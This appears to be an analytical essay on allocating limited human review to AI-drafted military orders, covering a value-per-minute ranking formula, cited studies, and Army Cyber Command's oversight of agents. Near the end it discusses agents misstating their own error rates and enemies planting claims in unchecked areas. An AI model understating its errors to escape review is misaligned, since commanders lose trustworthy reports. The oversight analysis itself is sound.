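value per minute = (chance the claim is wrong × chance a check finds the error × cost if the error stands) / minutes to check

The severity of an error can be scored on any scale, as long as every claim uses the same one. In this invented example, a company advancing into its own artillery's fire scores 100 points.

| Claim | Chance wrong | Chance a check finds it | Cost if it stands | Minutes | Value per minute |
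|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link-up time with the next brigade | 0.10 | 0.9 | 40 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Unit designation | 0.05 | 0.95 | 20 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Phase line in a battalion's task | 0.03 | 0.8 | 100 | 4 | 0.6 |
| Assumption that the enemy reserve stays put | 0.30 | 0.2 | 100 | 20 | 0.3 |
| Paragraph numbering | 0.20 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.009 |

With ten minutes, a reviewer can check the first three claims in eight minutes. The remaining two minutes aren't enough for the assumption.

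The expected loss from an unchecked claim is the chance that it is wrong multiplied by the harm the error would do. That comes to 4 points for the link-up time, 1 for the unit designation, 3 for the phase line and 30 for the assumption, or 38 in all. The three checks remove about 7 points. The reviewer has used the ten minutes as well as possible, but 31 points remain, nearly all from the assumption.

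A full order makes this worse because it contains many claims of each kind. With 10 link-up times, 60 unit designations and 30 phase lines, the reviewers would need 210 minutes before they reached the first assumption. Six reviewers with half an hour each have 180 minutes, so they would never reach it.

A headquarters should therefore set aside time for assumptions before anyone starts on the list. Assumptions and factual claims need different reviewers, so they should go on separate lists, even though the formula gives a higher score to checking phase lines, where 20 minutes saves 12 points, than to checking the assumption, where the same time saves 6.

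The formula also covers only checks, and a desk check can rarely determine what an enemy will do. Suppose a planner instead spends the 20 minutes on a branch plan that would halve the loss if the reserve did move. That saves 15 points, or 0.75 a minute, more than the phase line check saves. Planners know their main assumptions before the agent writes anything, so they can do this work early.

Working down the ranked list can also waste time when some checks are long. A reviewer with 23 minutes who does this saves 7 points in the first eight minutes, and the remaining 15 minutes are too few to check the assumption. Checking the assumption and the link-up time instead takes all 23 minutes and saves 9.6 points.

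A reviewer can save time by checking claims from the same source together. Checking the first phase line takes four minutes because the reviewer has to find the overlay and follow the line through the artillery annex. If checking the next one takes only 20 seconds, the value of that check rises from 0.6 to 7.2 per minute of review. A useful list would therefore rank these claims as groups.

### A test on 720 answers

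Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, tested almost the same formula. They multiplied the chance that an answer was wrong by how easily someone could correct it and by its impact, then divided by the cost of review. They used 720 answers about financial tables and scientific claims, half of them deliberately made wrong, and simulated a review that could cover 144.

The full formula and a simpler ranking based only on the chance of being wrong were both nearly as good as possible at sending wrong answers to a reviewer. There were 360 wrong answers and the review had room for only 144, so at least 60 percent had to go unreviewed, and both rankings came close to that minimum. But they selected different wrong answers. The available evidence contained a definite correction for about 102 of those selected by the full formula, compared with about 43 for the simpler ranking.

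The full formula selected 93 percent of the wrong numbers but none of the answers that stretched a finding beyond the evidence. It left 67 percent of the total error when errors were weighted by severity, while the simpler ranking left 55 percent. The worst errors in the test were hard to correct, so multiplying by ease of correction pushed them down the list. The enemy reserve in the invented example moves down the list for the same reason.

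Park and colleagues gave credit only for errors that the evidence could correct. But an officer who finds a shaky assumption and can't correct it can still warn the commander, so a staff should estimate the chance of finding an error, as in the formula above, whether or not anyone can fix it. The test was also limited because no person reviewed anything, the researchers chose the weights, and every check in the main test took the same effort.

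### Software, random checks, second readers and a cap

Before human review, software can compare every unit name, control measure, grid reference and time in a draft with the higher headquarters' order. If it finds nine in ten wrong unit designations, the chance that a given designation is still wrong falls from 0.05 to 0.005. A human check of that designation is then worth about 0.1 a minute, so it now ranks below checking the assumption.

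False alarms use up some of the time saved. If software compares 300 claims and wrongly flags 5 percent of them, reviewers have 15 false alarms to clear. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reduces false alarms by first proposing possible errors in a scientific solution and then testing each one repeatedly. The system found errors in published papers that the original authors confirmed.

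Few of the solutions the system filters are good, so discarding most of the bad ones saves experts a lot of reading. Most claims in a military order are right, and the danger is that a wrong one gets through. A headquarters could use such a system to add claims to the list that reviewers check, but it shouldn't count a claim as checked just because the system found no problem with it.

Reviewers can estimate the agent's error rate, the first number in the formula, by checking low-ranked claims at random. Suppose they check 20 such claims from each daily order, which takes 40 minutes at two minutes each. After 30 days they have checked 600. If six were wrong, the true error rate among low-ranked claims is probably between 0.5 and 2.2 percent.

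A single day's sample reveals little about that day's order. If 4 of 400 claims are wrong, a random check of 20 claims misses all four 81 percent of the time. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) calculates how much evidence a clean sample provides as a document grows. In its main example, a document has an even chance of being sound, an unsound one contains two false claims, and a reviewer checks five claims at random without making mistakes.

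| Claims in the document | Chance that an unsound document passes | Chance that a document is sound, given that it passed | Checks needed to be 80 percent sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | 82% | 5 |
| 80 | 88% | 53% | 40 |

If a reviewer finds no errors in a sample of the longer document, their confidence in it rises from 50 percent to only 53. Simulations with claims from two fact-checking datasets gave nearly identical results, but this was inevitable because the researchers sampled the claims the way the formula assumes. Confidence fell much less in longer documents when errors grew in proportion to length. With one claim in five false, the chance that a document was sound after passing the check fell from 82 percent at ten claims to 76 percent at 80. An agent's longer orders probably contain more errors, though perhaps not in strict proportion to length.

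The staff can also shift its checks as results come in. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) proposes this for companies that combine cheap AI predictions with a limited number of human checks. Each check corrects an estimate and shows how unreliable the AI is on that kind of task, so the next check can go where it will reduce error most for its cost. If the first ten random checks of a fuel annex turned up three errors, a chief of staff would move reviewers there.

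The most serious claims may need more than one reader. The example assumes that a check catches a wrong phase line 80 percent of the time. A second, equally good reader working independently would cut the share of missed errors from 20 percent to 4 percent. But the first reader has already removed most of the risk, so the second check is worth only 0.12 points a minute, less than half as much as checking the assumption.

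If the penalty for the error were 500 points instead of 100, the second check would be worth 0.6. Few claims are that serious, though a claim about where the line lies beyond which artillery may fire without further clearance might be. The second reader should look up the value before seeing the first reader's answer, as the two chart operators did at Natick.

When reviewers can't get through even the top of the list, the headquarters can limit what its agents produce. *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical paper on using AI to discover new knowledge, shows that if checking a result takes far more resources than generating one, the speed of checking limits the rate of discovery. If reviewers have 360 minutes a day and need 90 minutes to check each product's most important claims, they can handle four products a day. If the agents draft five a day, seven will be waiting after a week, and many of those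 will be out of date.

A limit on the number of products would encourage staff sections to make each one longer. Bańka and Chudziak recommend either scaling the checks with the number of claims or limiting length. In *NOVA*'s simple model, checking time can grow faster than length. If the exponent were 1.5, a document twice as long would take 2.8 times as long to check. So a cap on review minutes would work better than a cap on the number of products.

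Someone also has to be able to lift the cap. If the enemy breaks through, a commander may want a fragmentary order out in ten minutes even if nobody has checked it. The staff should tell the commander and the battalions which claims nobody has checked.

### Shipping containers and clinical trials

Other fields have used risk-based checking for years. Evidence from customs inspections shows that an organization can use a risk ranking for a long time without finding out whether it works.

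US Customs and Border Protection can't examine every shipping container that arrives by sea. Its Automated Targeting System uses a set of weighted rules to score each shipment's risk, and officers use the system to choose which shipments to examine. In 2004, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that customs adjust its targeting based on what inspectors found. According to FreightWaves' *GAO repeats recommendation for better Customs container targeting*, the auditors also wanted better random inspections as a benchmark for the automated scores.

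Two years later, GAO found that customs still couldn't give reasonable assurance that the system picked out the most dangerous containers. Customs planned to compare random inspections with targeted ones but had not yet done so. GAO's *Supply Chain Security* (2012) again called for regular assessments. GAO wanted customs to change the weights only when tests showed the new set worked better than the alternatives, and the Department of Homeland Security agreed.

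GAO found that Customs lacked the evidence to show that its targeting worked, not that the targeting had failed. Smuggled weapons of mass destruction are so rare that ordinary inspections may never provide that evidence. A headquarters can get such evidence more easily, because errors in orders are more common and its staff can plant some as a test.

Clinical trials provide more encouraging evidence. Trial sponsors send monitors to hospitals to compare the trial data with patients' records, which takes a lot of time. Brosteanu, Schwarz and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-adapted monitoring is not inferior to extensive on-site monitoring*, randomly assigned trial sites to extensive visits or to monitoring adjusted to the trial's risk. The risk-based approach was not inferior, meaning that any disadvantage stayed within a margin the researchers had accepted.

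Brosteanu and colleagues also observe that past extensive monitoring often concentrated on comparing data with source records and overlooked systematic problems in how sites ran their trials. A staff that spends all its review time checking grid references could likewise miss a bad scheme of maneuver.

Monitors at University Hospital Basel used the same risk-based method. *Generating evidence on a risk-based monitoring approach in the academic setting* reports that their 214 visits to 43 studies produced 2,961 findings. About 46 percent were administrative, 49 percent concerned patients' rights, and under 5 percent concerned anything else. The monitors worried that they visited too rarely to notice systematic errors. The hospital had no comparison group, so it is unclear whether more frequent visits would have found them.

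A headquarters could test its ranking with a method from *Triggered or routine site monitoring visits for randomised controlled trials* (Stenning, Cragg and colleagues, 2018). In three cancer trials, the researchers paired each site that had set off a warning with a similar site that hadn't, and monitors visited both within four weeks. Academic trials had widely used such warnings, but nobody had formally evaluated them. A staff could pair each claim rated risky with a claim of the same kind rated safe, and check both. If the two groups had the same error rate, the staff's estimates of which claims are likely to be wrong would not help it choose what to review.

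### Army Cyber Command's task force

Army Cyber Command, which runs and defends the Army's networks, ranks whole tasks rather than individual claims. In April 2026 it set up Task Force Lexington, eight to ten people who build agents for jobs such as data engineer and exploitation analyst. Some of the agents' work is ordinary staff work. According to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’* (2026), the task force also helps people write situation reports.

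According to AFCEA's *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI* (2026), an agent starts with a job qualification record, as a soldier would, then carries out missions while a person watches, and the task force retrains it if it makes a mistake. DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) reports that the agents first worked in a sandbox, a closed test environment, and later on the Army's live network.

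Ceder, writing for Military Times, reports that a governance board within the command decides, for each task, whether to let the agent do it alone or have a person check it. *Forging the Future* (Roman, 2025) reports that the command already had an AI Governance Board in 2025, which first oversaw an automated document reviewer that the public affairs office was testing.

In October 2026, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads the command, said that people still checked all the agents' work and that no agent had yet strayed. He also said that an agent had done in two days what took an analytics support officer six months, or about 130 working days. If checking the result took only a tenth as long as producing it by hand, a person would need 13 days to check two days of output. The daily check-ins that MeriTalk describes can't be full reviews at that speed unless the work is unusually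 easy to check. This puts pressure on the board to release some tasks.

Deciding by task lets the board make its decisions before an operation, so reviewers don't have to score anything during it. But a single task can contain claims of very different importance. A situation report might list a dozen routine events and one destroyed bridge. If the board let an agent write situation reports unsupervised, nobody would check the claim about the bridge. The board could instead let the agent do the task but require a person to check any claim about a route, a boundary or friendly troops.

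None of these accounts gives the error rate an agent must achieve. A clean record is strong evidence only if it is long. After 300 correct results in a row, the board could be 95 percent confident that the error rate was below 1 percent, provided the next tasks resemble the earlier ones. For an error that could kill people, 1 percent may still be far too high. A cautious board would also restart the count after each retraining.

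The command may relax its checks in wartime. In May 2026, it brought together executives from 14 technology companies for a tabletop exercise about a cyber war in the Pacific. Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry* (2026) reports that Eubank left the exercise wanting a "risk acceptance continuum". Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber advisor, asked whether human involvement should depend on the situation.

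The staff can include this idea in the ranking formula by setting a penalty for delay. If each minute of waiting subtracts 0.5 points, the link-up time, the unit designation and the phase line are still worth checking, but the order shouldn't wait for the assumption, which someone can keep working on after the order goes out. During a fast cyberattack, delay might do more harm than any check could prevent. The Army is preparing for such cases with Project Griffin, a $2.6 million pilot that went to Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology in October, according to ExecutiveGov's *Army Taps AWS, WWT for Project Griffin, AI Cyber Pilot*. Its agents are to respond to intrusions within limits that people set.

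### Where a ranked list can go wrong

Staff sections can estimate the checking times and error rates used in the ranking from their own records. How serious an error would be depends on how much risk the commander will accept, so the commander should approve the estimates of seriousness. Otherwise each section has a reason to rate its own annex as the most important, or as too minor to need checking.

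Small changes in the estimates can reorder the list. Doubling the severity of a wrong phase line in the example would put it level with the link-up time. In Park and colleagues' test, adding 0.2 to the scores for ease of correction erased the formula's advantage. When they changed those scores at random by up to 0.3, the formula still did better 84 percent of the time. A staff could use three broad bands of severity, such as 1, 20 and 100 points, so that a moderate misjudgment wouldn't move a claim to another band. It could set the bands before an operation and follow GAO's advice to change them only on evidence.

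The formula also treats each error separately, though some errors do harm only in combination. Suppose an order schedules a bridge to open 30 minutes before a fuel convoy arrives, but the bridge will open 20 minutes later than the order says and the convoy will arrive 20 minutes earlier. The margin is enough to absorb either error alone, but together they leave the convoy waiting at a closed bridge for ten minutes, perhaps within range of enemy artillery.

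Each of those claims would rank near the bottom of the list. Reviewers can't check every pair of claims, because an order with 400 claims has 79,800 pairs, which would take 2,660 hours at two minutes each. They could instead pick the few events where units depend on each other, such as link-ups, bridge crossings and resupply, and check all the claims about each event together. A rehearsal does this too, when there is time for one.

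An enemy who learns the ranking can target the claims nobody checks. If reviewers always check phase lines and never the reports on minor roads, a false report about a minor road has the best chance of getting into the order. The estimated chance of error for those reports would be too low, because it was based on honest mistakes. Random checks help because any kind of claim might then be checked. If reviewers check a random one in 20 low-ranked claims and an enemy plants ten false ones, they will check at least one of the false claims about 40 percent of the time.

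For some of the random checks, the reviewer has to go back to the drone video or call the patrol, because a planted claim will match the false report it came from. An enemy could also plant alarming reports to use up review time, which is a reason to limit how many automatic warnings can move ahead in the review queue.

The agent that wrote the draft may underestimate its chance of error, even though asking it is the quickest way to get an estimate. The misreading that made it reverse two phase lines may also make it confident about them. If it put the chance of error at 0.003 instead of 0.03, the value of checking the phase line would fall from 0.6 to 0.06 a minute, well below that of checking the assumption.

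In the main test by Park and colleagues, ranking answers by stated confidence left 79.3 percent of the wrong ones unreviewed, hardly better than the 80 percent left by random selection. In a smaller trial of 200 answers, confidence did slightly better, leaving 76 percent. A separate AI model acting as a verifier left 64 percent, close to the best possible 60 percent. The errors were introduced deliberately, so a model might judge its own natural mistakes differently.

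A headquarters that used a second model this way would still need people to find out how good it was. Bui and Mai (2026), in *Who Should Verify?*, studied how many independently verified answers a team must collect to show that its chosen AI review procedure is nearly as good as the best available. In some cases a single answer would be enough, but a team that doesn't know which one must expect to need about half, or 50 human checks for 99 unresolved items.

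Until it has that evidence, a staff could first rank claims for review by the error rates found in random checks, then use a model's warnings only to move claims up the list. A model's high confidence in a claim wouldn't move it down. A model that warns too often would take up some review time, so the chief of staff could limit it to ten warnings per order.
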